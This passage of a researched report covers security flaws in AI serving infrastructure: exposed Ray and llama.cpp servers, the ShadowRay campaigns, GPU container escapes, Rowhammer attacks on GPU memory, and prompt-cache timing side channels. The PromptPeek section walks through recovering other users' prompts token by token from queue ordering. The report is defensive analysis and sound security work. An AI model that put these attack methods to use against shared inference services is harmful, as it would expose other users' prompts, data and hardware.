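Removing pickle doesn't solve the problem if a port still accepts messages from anyone. llama.cpp, an engine popular with people who run models on their own computers, is written in C and C++ and does not use pickle. Its optional RPC server lets several machines share the work of one model, but has no built-in login. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw in this server, CVE-2026-137567, made public on 26 November. For one unusual kind of input, the server did not check that data fit into the memory set aside for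 it. A stranger could use this to overwrite other memory and run code.

The developers had released a fix, build b12658, two days earlier, and nobody had reported an attack. They had also warned users that the RPC server was a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept, unsuitable for open networks. The flaw was the third critical one in that server in about five weeks. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) records a similar one from April, also caused by a missing size check. Such bugs are common in C and C++ programs. If the server had required a login, only people with access could have exploited them.

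### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. The company Anyscale leads its development, and AI developers use it to prepare data and to train and serve models. A user submits a program, which Ray calls a job, and Ray's scheduler divides the work among the machines in the cluster. Until November 2025, the open-source version could not check who submitted a job, so anyone who could reach its dashboard could run any program on the cluster.

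Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, reported Ray's lack of a login as a vulnerability, which was catalogued as CVE-2023-48022. Its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is marked "Disputed" because Anyscale, Ray's developer, does not accept that the missing login is a flaw.

Anyscale gave its reasons in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). A vulnerability normally lets people do something they had no permission to do. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so everyone with access to a cluster already has permission to run code on it. Security therefore depends on operators keeping untrusted machines away from the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared it would create a "facade of security". Users might see a password prompt and conclude they could safely put the cluster on the internet.

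Ray's design partly justifies that fear. Its components send one another pickled objects, and Ray's *Security* explains that Ray doesn't isolate the jobs on a cluster from one another or give developers different access rights. One password would therefore give access to everything on the cluster. Operators with the right tools can also isolate a cluster. Google Cloud recommends Kubernetes network policies, rules about which containers may connect to which, because Ray accepted jobs without a login.

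When Ray gained an optional login in November 2025, the security company VulnCheck registered a new vulnerability because the login was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that the CVE programme rejected the entry six days later. The programme found no valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model and added that the entry conflicted with the one from 2023.

Critics reply that many users don't isolate their clusters, despite the instructions in the documentation. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, also argue that disputing a flaw does harm, because it leaves operators with no fixed version to upgrade to. A cluster with the latest software may be as exposed as an old one. Tools that look for faulty code don't detect the problem, since Ray is working as its developers intended.

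Ray's developers once accepted part of this criticism. An early version of Ray's *Security* documentation said that a secured network "is not always feasible" and offered a password for Ray's internal database. Later guidance relied entirely on the network for security.

Anyscale is right that running code is not a fault in a program built to run code. Whether Ray's developers should still protect users who don't follow the instructions depends largely on how many such users there are and what happens to them.

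### The two ShadowRay campaigns

Attackers were exploiting exposed Ray clusters by late 2023. Oligo Security disclosed the campaign in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. Its researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that the attackers had compromised thousands of servers in various industries, mined cryptocurrency on them, stolen passwords and keys, and copied data from running AI programs. Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and published a tool for checking whether a cluster is reachable from outside.

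In early November 2025 the researchers found a second campaign by different attackers, which may have started as early as September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs as a normal user would, and used Ray's scheduler to run their mining program on every machine in the cluster. They then used the hijacked clusters to search the internet for more victims. Comments in the attackers' programs suggest that a language model wrote the programs.

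The attackers mainly stole computing time. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers looked for clusters with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour each. To avoid attention, they limited processor use to about 60 percent and hid their GPU use from Ray. In one case the dashboard showed 0 percent GPU use while the mining program occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory.

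The attackers also took database passwords, including one that gave full control of a database used by a live application. Some compromised machines held cloud credentials, proprietary models and users' data, and one had access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could reach this material, but don't show that they copied all of it. The evidence for stolen computing time is stronger, because the researchers could read the attackers' program files and the job histories on the victims' dashboards.

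Closing the attackers' accounts had little effect. GitLab, which hosted their programs, removed them on 5 November 2025, but by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours. The clusters remained reachable throughout, and no Ray update available at the time would have blocked access to them.

### How many servers are exposed

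Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They used Shodan, a search engine that records which programs answer at internet addresses. They acknowledge that some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers. The article describes the growth as tenfold, but an increase from a few thousand to 230,000 would be much larger than that.

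Other surveys looked at AI software more broadly. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) searched FOFA, a similar search engine, for the typical page titles, response headers and ports of 15 programs. One was Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, which has no login of its own. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by the company Mysterium VPN of AI endpoints (addresses where an AI service answers). Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* covers a scan for Ollama by the security company Rapid7.

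| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 15 programs for running or using language models | 320,102 |
| | | of these, Ollama | 155,423 |
| | | of these, vLLM | 6,077 |
| | | of these, Ray Serve | 365 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Ray | Over 230,000 |
| Paganini | Reported September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Ransomfeed | November 2026 | Ollama | 7,675 |

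The larger Ray figure is more than 600 times the smaller one, mainly because it covers Ray clusters used for any purpose. Hou and colleagues' smaller figure covers only Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to a model, and they looked for it by its page title on one port.

For Ollama, the first count is 20 times the second. Most of these servers are unlikely to have disappeared in a year and a half, since Censys, another company that scans the internet, found that the number of exposed AI tools grew by more than 60 percent in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*). The gap more likely comes from how the servers were counted. A search engine's index can contain old entries and decoys, whereas a scan on a single day finds only what answers that day, and researchers differ in how strictly they check that a server is real.

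The surveys also differ in what they count as an AI server. Hou and colleagues included about 29,000 Jupyter notebooks and FastAPI pages, which programmers use for all sorts of work. They also counted services rather than machines, so a computer running both Ollama and a chat interface could appear twice.

None of the totals counts the servers that an attacker could take over. In the Mysterium VPN survey, only 2 percent of endpoints had a login at the level of HTTP, the protocol that web pages use. A check of this kind can miss the login pages that many chat programs show, so the other 98 percent are not necessarily open to everyone. Rapid7's scan comes closer to measuring misuse. On 4,209 of the 7,675 Ollama servers, or 55 percent, the names of the stored models contained what the company interpreted as signs of unauthorised activity.

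The critics are clearly right that many users do not follow the advice to isolate their servers. Even by the lowest count, owners had left thousands of servers unisolated, and intruders had apparently already accessed more than half of them. For Ray, the hijacked clusters are better evidence than the disputed total.

### Attacks from inside the trusted network

Isolation can also fail for people who follow the advice. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), an article on Anyscale's website, describes an attack on developers who ran Ray on their own laptops. Outsiders could not connect to these copies of Ray, but the developer's web browser could, and a browser runs code from the sites it visits.

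Ray's developers had anticipated this and made Ray reject requests labelled as coming from a browser. But Firefox and Safari allow a web page's code to change that label. Attackers changed it and used DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat an outside website and a program on the user's own machine as the same site. They could run commands on a developer's laptop as soon as the developer opened a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) adds that attackers could use the same method against other Ray installations on the laptop's network.

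Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025, but anyone running an older version remained exposed. Almost nine months later, on 17 August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

GPUStack, an open-source program for managing GPU clusters, had a login but didn't always require it. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) explains that before version 2.2.0 the program treated every request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. Many operators run a reverse proxy on the same machine to receive visitors' encrypted connections and pass their requests to GPUStack. Those requests all appeared to come from the machine itself, so every visitor was treated as an administrator. A firewall that looked for suspicious requests would not have helped,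 because an attacker could send a normal one.

GPUStack's developers published the flaw and the fix on 31 July 2026. They confirmed in their advisory that intruders had attacked an installation of version 2.1.1 by registering their own inference engines, which gave them remote control of the server. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 9 November. Upgrading fixes the flaw but does not remove anything intruders have already installed.

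Both cases show that a request from a trusted place may not come from a trusted person. A malicious model file creates the same problem because its code runs inside the protected network, where it can reach every port that the firewall hides from outside. JFrog made the same point about LMCache, according to The Hacker News. A firewall reduces the risk, but any machine that can still connect to a service can run code on it.

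Ray now has a login that addresses part of this. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a secret token that all components of a cluster share. Ray checks the token on every request, including those between its internal services, except for some traffic within a single machine. A malicious web page can't read or guess the token, so the attack through the browser fails even if the request reaches Ray. On Kubernetes, Ray's companion software KubeRay creates and distributes the token automatically, which removes much of the inconvenience.

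Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default setting, so the token protects only users who turn it on. In August 2026 Saglam wrote that Anyscale was working towards enabling it by default but gave no date. He called isolation and authentication complementary and recommended both, which is close to what the critics had asked for. The remaining difference is the default setting, which matters most for people who never read the security page.

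Anyscale's original worry about a false sense of security still applies. Anyone with the token can run any program on the cluster, and a thief needs to find the token on only one machine. Ray still does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other, so two teams that must not see each other's data need separate clusters, and neither can use the other's idle GPUs.

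## Sharing graphics processors between customers: the NVIDIA container flaw of 2025

Giving every customer separate machines keeps them apart but leaves GPUs idle. Many providers therefore put several customers on one machine, and some put them on one GPU. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, less than a fifth of an 80 GB GPU, so four customers with models that size could split the cost of the GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model that runs on four GPUs leaves four more in a typical server to rent to another customer.

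Unlike chatbot users, these customers run containers with their own programs on the provider's hardware, and the provider has to assume that some customers are hostile. An intruder who gets code onto a server through a malicious model file or an open port is in much the same position as a hostile customer.

### How a container gets access to a GPU

Containers on the same machine, called the host, share its kernel, which includes the GPU's driver. The driver assigns GPU memory, passes work to the chip and keeps each program's GPU memory separate from the others' (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *GPUBreach*).

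A container can't bring its own driver, because it has no kernel of its own to load the driver into. It also can't access the GPU at first, because Linux represents hardware as special files and a new container's file system doesn't include the ones for the GPU. Finally, the container needs NVIDIA libraries that are compatible with the host's driver, and whoever built the container could not know which driver the host would have.

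A helper program on the host solves this by preparing each container as it starts. For NVIDIA's GPUs the helper is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and the process goes roughly like this:

1. A user asks for a container with a GPU.
2. The container software sets up the container's private file system but does not yet start the program inside.
3. At fixed points, called hooks, it runs the toolkit.
4. The toolkit adds the GPU's device files and the matching libraries to the container.
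5. The container's own program starts, with no special rights on the host.

The fourth step changes what a container can reach, which an ordinary program must not be able to do. The toolkit therefore runs as root on the host while working on files that a customer supplied.

### The NVIDIAScape flaw

In May 2025 researchers from Wiz, a cloud security company, showed how to escape the container at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin. They won $30,000 for it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0.

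Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to environment variables, which are named settings that a Linux program receives when it starts. A container can define its own, which is harmless as long as only programs inside the container receive them. But one of the toolkit's hooks, a helper program that ran as root on the host, inherited the container's settings. Some settings affect which code a program loads, so a customer could make the hook load code from their own container. That code then ran outside the container with full control of the machine.

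An attacker could build the malicious container with three lines of instructions, and the attack did not depend on guessing memory addresses or winning a race against another program. Someone with root access on the host can read the files and memory of every container there, including other customers' model weights and data. A firewall does not stop the attack, because the customer delivers it inside a container that the provider has agreed to run.

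NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July 2025, and Wiz described the flaw two days later. Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 are vulnerable, though those before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in one operating mode. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. The flaw also affected NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. The Hacker News reports that Operator versions up to 25.3.0 are vulnerable and that 25.3.1 is fixed. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable, but its instructions for older versions imply that 25.3.1 is safe. Anyone who could not upgrade immediately could disable the faulty hook.

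The Hacker News also reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37 percent of cloud environments, but doesn't explain how Wiz counted. Wiz scans its customers' cloud accounts for vulnerable software, so the figure is most likely the share of those accounts with at least one affected copy of the toolkit. If so, it includes companies that run only their own containers on their own GPUs, where an attack would need a malicious container from outside, perhaps one a developer downloaded. The danger was greatest at services that run different customers' containers side by side, and the figure doesn't show how many of those there were.

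There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". But CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the details, so it doesn't cover later attacks. The entry also includes an automated forecast of about a 3 percent chance of attacks within 30 days, higher than for 88 percent of catalogued flaws.

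In 2024 Wiz disclosed an earlier flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which also let a container take over the host. Researchers later found a way around the fix. Wiz had also used similar escapes to reach customer data at two hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. It concluded that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that providers should add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization.

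### Four ways to divide a GPU

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one physical machine and can hand a real GPU to one of them. The other common ways to divide GPUs let several programs use the same chip:

| Method | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants still share | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns (time-slicing) | Its own memory addresses, and the processor during its turn | GPU memory, the host's driver | Switching time, and whatever the current program leaves idle |
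| Running at once (Multi-Process Service, MPS) | Its own memory addresses | GPU memory, processor, memory bandwidth, the host's driver | Very little |
| Hardware partitions (Multi-Instance GPU, MIG) | A fixed share of the processor, cache and memory | The connection to the host and, for containers, the host's driver | Unused parts of each partition, and some memory that fits in none |
| One whole GPU per virtual machine | The GPU, its driver and a kernel | The hypervisor and the rest of the server | Everything the tenant does not use |

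With time-slicing, every program's data stays in GPU memory while the others run. The GPU translates each program's memory addresses separately, so a program has no valid address for another program's data. But time-slicing alone does not prevent one program from taking most of the memory, and a hardware error can stop all the programs.

MPS makes better use of the chip because a small program rarely keeps the whole processor busy. But tenants slow one another down when they compete for memory bandwidth, and some faults in one program also crash the others.

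MIG gives firmer guarantees but is rigid. An 80 GB H100 can have at most seven partitions. Seven of the smallest, at 10 GB each, leave 10 GB unused. A 14 GB model is too big for these and needs a 20 GB partition. Lin and colleagues also cite work by Zhang, Allen and colleagues that challenged MIG's isolation by examining the GPU's caches of recent address translations.

None of the first three methods would have stopped NVIDIAScape, because they divide the GPU but leave the toolkit running on the host, where an attacker with root controls the driver that manages every share. With one GPU per virtual machine, the customer's containers, the toolkit and the driver can run inside the customer's virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes from a container gets root on a machine they were already renting.

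### Leftover data in GPU memory

Separate addresses protect data only if the GPU also clears memory before another program uses it. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed in *LeftoverLocals* that many GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast work area inside the processor. Language models use this memory heavily to multiply large tables of numbers. When one program finished on these GPUs, its last numbers stayed in local memory, and the next program on the same GPU could read them.

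On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers recovered about 5.5 MB of data each time the GPU ran part of the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, this added up to about 181 MB per question, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision. The reconstructed text had small mistakes. In an example from TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*, it contained "Facebook" where the model had written the name of a similar company.

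The CERT Coordination Center lists AMD, Apple and Qualcomm among the affected manufacturers. The researchers did not see the problem on NVIDIA's GPUs, which most AI data centres use. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 and lists AMD's MI300X, a data-centre chip, as affected. The attacker also had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so the risk was much lower for a provider that gave each customer a whole GPU.

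Clearing the memory is difficult because a model runs many small GPU programs for every token, and each may leave data behind. TechRepublic reports that programmers would have to change every GPU program that uses local memory. They would also have to check that the compiler keeps the new instructions, because compilers tend to delete work whose result the program never uses. AMD instead planned a new operating mode to prevent the leak. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) shows that this version of Linux had still deferred its fix six months after the disclosure.

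### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

An attacker can also damage another customer's data without access to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads one row very rapidly, charge leaks from the rows beside it, and some of their bits can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been a known problem in ordinary computer memory since 2014. The chip refreshes all charges many times a second and gives extra refreshes to the rows beside busy ones, but attackers draw the extra refreshes away by also reading decoy rows.

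*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of this on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that some cloud providers also rent out. Tests on four sections of its memory changed only eight bits, but one was enough to ruin an image-recognition model.

The damage was so large because of how computers store weights. A 16-bit number has five bits for its exponent, and the highest of these stands for 16. If that bit changes from 0 to 1, the number is multiplied by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In five image models, a single changed bit reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, in the worst case from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The server reported no error, because 655 is a valid number. The researchers did not test a large language model this way.

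In 2026 the attacks became much more dangerous. *GPUBreach* targeted page tables, which the GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into places in memory. The GPU keeps these tables in the same memory as everyone's data. By changing a bit in its own page table, an ordinary program could gain access to the table itself and then read or write anything on the GPU. Lin and colleagues used this to steal cryptographic keys and language model weights from other programs.

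They then took over the host. The host's driver exchanges messages with the GPU through shared memory, and it used a length from the GPU without checking it. As in NVIDIAScape, a privileged program on the host accepted a value that an attacker could control. The attack worked even with protection from the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of the host's main memory a device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that gained control of the host only when the IOMMU was off.

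All these attacks failed against error-correcting code (ECC), an optional feature on such cards. ECC uses 6.25 percent of the memory to store extra data that lets the GPU repair one wrong bit and detect two. It slows programs by up to 10 percent. Two cloud providers that the GPUBreach team checked rented out vulnerable card models with ECC off by default.

ECC was not enough against the next attack. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to read the rows beside the target more often than the decoys, which produced far more errors. They also compared the results on the A6000 with those of the earlier attacks:

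| Attack | Changed bits per GB, ECC off | Works with ECC on | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Ruined image models |
| GeForge | 18 | No | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Control of the host, IOMMU on |

With so many errors, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. Over four days of testing with ECC on, the A6000 had 94 double errors, about one an hour. ECC detects these but can't repair them, so the card stops every program and needs a reset. If restoring service takes 0.3 hours each time, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After 18 hours the card had used up its spare rows in one section of memory and reported itself as defective. A hostile customer could therefore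 make a provider lose a GPU even if nobody else was using it.

The researchers also gained root on the host with ECC on. With double errors, they had about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped, and the attack worked only with the IOMMU off. A triple error made ECC "repair" the data to another wrong value without stopping the card, so they could gain root even with the IOMMU on. They found only one such error with ECC on, and preparing the attack took about four days. This proves that ECC and the IOMMU can fail even when used together, but it is little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

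The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gave root access on four card models with error correction (ECC) on. The paper shows this result only for the A6000, because the other three cards (the A4000, A4500 and A5000) were rented from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. With ECC off, the attack changed bits on all four.

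Most large models run on different hardware, data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use HBM, memory stacked in layers beside the processor. Lin and colleagues found no changed bits on an A100 in 2025, and the GPUThor team found none on an A30, which also uses HBM, or on several newer cards. These chips may resist Rowhammer, or researchers may not have found the right pattern of reads for them. NVIDIA has warned that several generations of its GPUs may be affected.

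No software update can repair the memory chips. In August 2026, NVIDIA advised operators to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for unusual numbers of memory errors, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where security matters most, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that shares computers among research institutions. AMD also recommends ECC for its GDDR6 cards. A more complete defence would count the reads of every row and refresh the neighbouring rows in time, but this requires new memory chips.

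### Virtual machines as the boundary

Large cloud companies mostly rent out GPUs by attaching one or more whole GPUs to a virtual machine, and customers run their containers inside it. This arrangement limits nearly all the attacks above. A container escape stays within the customer's virtual machine, and no other customer's data is on the GPU while an attacker is using it. The provider has to keep the IOMMU on, because otherwise the GPU could reach memory that belongs to other virtual machines.

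The hypervisor can have flaws too, but it exposes far fewer functions to a customer's programs than a full Linux kernel does, so there is less to attack. Some providers save money by splitting a GPU among several virtual machines, but those customers again depend on shared driver software on the host and, unless the provider uses MIG, on the same GPU memory.

A virtual machine needs some main memory for its own kernel and takes longer to start than a container, but both overheads are small for a model that needs minutes to load. Idle hardware is the larger expense. If a GPU rents for $3.50 an hour, which is within the range that Lumelsky and Elbaz gave for an A100, a customer who shares it equally with three others pays about $0.88 an hour. Renting the whole GPU costs $2.62 an hour more, or about $23,000 a year, even if the model uses only a quarter of it.

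Customers who don't trust the hypervisor can rent a dedicated host, a physical server that no one else uses. At the same price per GPU, a host with eight GPUs costs about $245,000 a year, even if the customer needs only two. Dedicated hosts also leave the provider with more spare capacity that it can't rent to anyone else. The Next Web points out that advice against sharing conflicts with the business of companies that sell GPU time by the hour.

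A provider should clear a GPU before passing it from one customer to the next. An A100 can write about 2 TB per second to its memory, so overwriting all 80 GB takes around 40 milliseconds, and a full reset, which should also clear the smaller memories inside the processor, takes seconds. The next customer's model then has to load from the beginning, which takes far longer. A provider that moves GPUs between customers many times a day therefore has a reason to leave each GPU with one customer for longer, even when that customer has little work for it.

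These measures protect customers from one another, but the provider can still read the data customers process unless the hardware also encrypts their memory and proves which software it is running.

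## Shared caches that reveal other users' prompts

Chatbot users share an inference engine, even though they don't run their own programs on the hardware. If they also share its prefix cache, any user who times the responses can infer from an unusually fast first token that someone else recently sent the same text.

Security researchers call this a side channel, an unintended signal from which people can infer private information. The engine is working as its developers intended, unlike when cache contents get mixed up between requests and one user can receive another's data. A login or a firewall doesn't help, because the attacker is a customer who sends valid requests.

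### The size of the signal

Suppose an engine processes prompts at 5,000 tokens per second. If the cache already holds the first 2,000 tokens of a prompt, the answer starts 0.4 seconds sooner, which a person could notice without any tools. But vLLM's cache works in blocks of 16 tokens, and one block saves only 16 / 5,000 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds.

Other users' traffic changes the delay by much more than the 3.2-millisecond gap. Averaging n measurements shrinks the random variation by a factor of √n, so if delays typically vary by 50 milliseconds, the attacker needs (50 / 1.6)², or nearly 1,000, measurements to reduce the variation to half the gap, 1.6 milliseconds. The first attempt also puts the guess into the cache, so repeated attempts match the attacker's own text. Before each new measurement, the engine has to discard that entry and the victim has to send the original prompt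 again.

Faster hardware makes the signal smaller. On an NVIDIA A100 with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token for a new text of 2,119 tokens and 32.8 milliseconds when the text was cached. The difference implies a processing speed of about 18,000 tokens per second, so a single cached block would save less than a millisecond.

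The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the attacker wants to know. vLLM's cache matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker reconstructing unknown text must guess all 16 at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>83</sup> possible blocks. But many prompts come from templates. Addagada points out that if a bank's assistant puts an eight-digit account number into a fixed sentence, only 100 million texts are possible. An attacker who wants to know whether the assistant has recently handled a particular account needs to test only one guess. If a long standard text follows the account number, a correct guess matches that text too, so the cache saves the computation for many blocks instead of one.

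### Reading prompts from the order of answers

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference, describes an attack that avoids measuring such small delays. The attack, PromptPeek, targeted the SGLang engine, whose cache matches text token by token. At the time, SGLang's scheduler moved waiting requests up the queue if the cache held more of their text. One matching token was enough to change a request's place, which the attacker could see from the order in which the answers came back.

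PromptPeek recovers a prompt one token at a time. Suppose the attacker already has the words "Imagine you are". A language model on the attacker's own computer proposes likely next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the". The attacker sends each guess as a separate request, among filler requests that keep the queue full. If another user's prompt continues with "an", the guess ending in "an" moves ahead of the other guesses in the queue. The attacker then adds "an" to the recovered text and guesses the next token.

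The researchers tested the attack on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, running on one A100:

| Type of prompt | Prompts tested | Fully recovered, nothing known | Guesses per prompt | Fully recovered, template known | Guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with gaps to fill in | 180 | 56 | 4,843 | 170 | 3,115 |
| Role descriptions | 153 | 120 | 1,502 | 151 | 1,234 |
| Instructions | 1,000 | 899 | 2,183 | 997 | 948 |

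Wu and colleagues report a 95 percent success rate for whole prompts, but they count partly recovered prompts as successes. The attack completely recovered less than a third of the fill-in prompts. The guess counts do not include the filler requests, and only one user was sending prompts in this test.

The attack guessed over 90 percent of tokens in fewer than ten attempts, though the first part of the word "Frankish" took 4,093. Knowing the template helps most when the secret is short. In one prompt that asked for a fitness plan, the attack recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

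The attack became less effective as the server got busier. With up to about 200 simulated users, it recovered nearly the whole prompt. Above that number, the cache filled and the engine discarded the victim's text before the attack had finished. Together, 200 simulated users sent less than one prompt per second, so a busy commercial engine could well exceed that load, although it may also have more memory.

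All the tests ran on the researchers' own GPU. In a large service, the attacker's requests would also have to reach the machine that holds the victim's text. SGLang's scheduling has changed since then. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) tested version 0.5.16, which serves requests in order of arrival by default, so a matching guess no longer overtakes the others.

### Who shares a cache with whom

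*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 companies that sell access to models. It compared response times for prompts that should already be cached with times for new prompts, and checked statistically whether they differed. Sending a prompt first from one account and then from another also showed which customers shared a cache.

Tests detected caching at eight of the companies. Seven of them shared cached prompts across all customers: Azure, Deepinfra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. The timing also revealed that this model reads strictly from left to right, which OpenAI had not published. A prompt that begins the same way as a cached one saves time only if the model reads in that order.

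After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five companies made changes, such as ending cache sharing between customers. The audit proved that customers had shared caches, but not that they could read one another's prompts, and the researchers failed when they tried to extract prompts from these services.

Providers now generally keep customers' caches separate, but they differ in who can share one. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, only members of the same organisation can share a cache. For Anthropic's Claude, the rule depends on where the customer buys access. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a summary from a third-party course, lists a separate cache for each workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) on Anthropic's own service and for each organisation on Amazon Bedrock. On Google's Vertex AI, only requests from the same project share a cache, according to Google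 Cloud.

Colleagues who share a cache can detect a match without timing responses, because OpenAI reports with each answer how many of the prompt's tokens came from the cache. An employee who sends the first pages of a confidential document may therefore learn that a colleague has sent the same pages. The matching text has to be at least 1,024 tokens long for recent models, which rules out short guesses. But Microsoft keeps caches for newer models on Azure for 24 hours by default, so a match can be detected many hours later.

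The separation between users can also fail when an application or reseller sits between them and the provider. Many of these companies send all their users' prompts through one account, so the provider treats the users as a single customer. According to Promptfoo's summary, *KeyPooling* found cache reuse between different customers in five such arrangements. The researchers had pooled the accounts deliberately, so the experiment shows that the leak is possible but not how common it is. Sun and Xiao report seeing resellers merge their clients' identities in live services.

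### When other traffic hides the signal

Timing attacks look more reliable on a quiet test machine than they are on a busy server. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing signal on a vLLM server while real users were on it. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA GB10, the chip in a small desktop machine.

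The study measures the gap between the average delays of cached and uncached prompts in units of the delays' typical variation. With only the server's normal traffic, the gap was 0.78 units. Most of this signal was lost when two programs sent steady additional requests, which reduced the gap to 0.21. With eight programs it was 0.08, but the differences between two and eight programs were too small to be statistically reliable.

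In a later experiment, Abu Bakar sent pairs of requests, one cached and one not. In normal traffic, the cached request was faster in 69.5 percent of pairs. When extra requests overlapped with the measurement about 61 percent of the time, it was faster in 52.5 percent, which is close to chance. An attacker who took a majority vote over nine pairs would be right about 90 percent of the time in normal traffic and 56 percent with the extra requests.

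The signal also fell sharply when vLLM ran one model across two machines. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive. Abu Bakar does not present heavy traffic as a defence. Cache hits still happen on a busy server, and an attacker can wait until traffic drops.

How requests are routed also affects what an attacker can learn. Sun and Xiao put four copies of a model behind a load balancer that sent requests to each in turn. A single guess about a 1,024-token text then revealed almost nothing, because it usually reached the wrong copy. But operators often prefer a balancer that sends each request to the copy that already has most of its text cached. This makes the cache more useful, but it also sends the attacker's guess to the copy that holds the victim's text.

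### A separate cache for each customer

The most direct defence is to prevent one customer's request from matching another's text. In vLLM, a request can include an extra value called `cache_salt`. The engine adds this value to the first block's hash, which changes the hash of every later block, so two identical prompts with different salts can't share any blocks.

An attacker who knew a victim's salt could copy it. Addagada therefore proposes deriving each salt from the customer's identity and a key that only the server holds, which takes one short calculation per request. If every customer has a different secret salt, no customer's request can hit a block that another customer's request created.

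Separate caches slow responses because the operator can no longer reuse one user's cached computation for another. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured an increase of 44 to 46 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

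These figures differ partly because the loss depends on how much text customers have in common. Chu and colleagues found that between 9 and 63 percent of the cached work in three public collections of prompts was reusable across users. Reuse within one user's own prompts ranged from 0 to 31 percent. A service whose customers all use the same long instructions loses the most.

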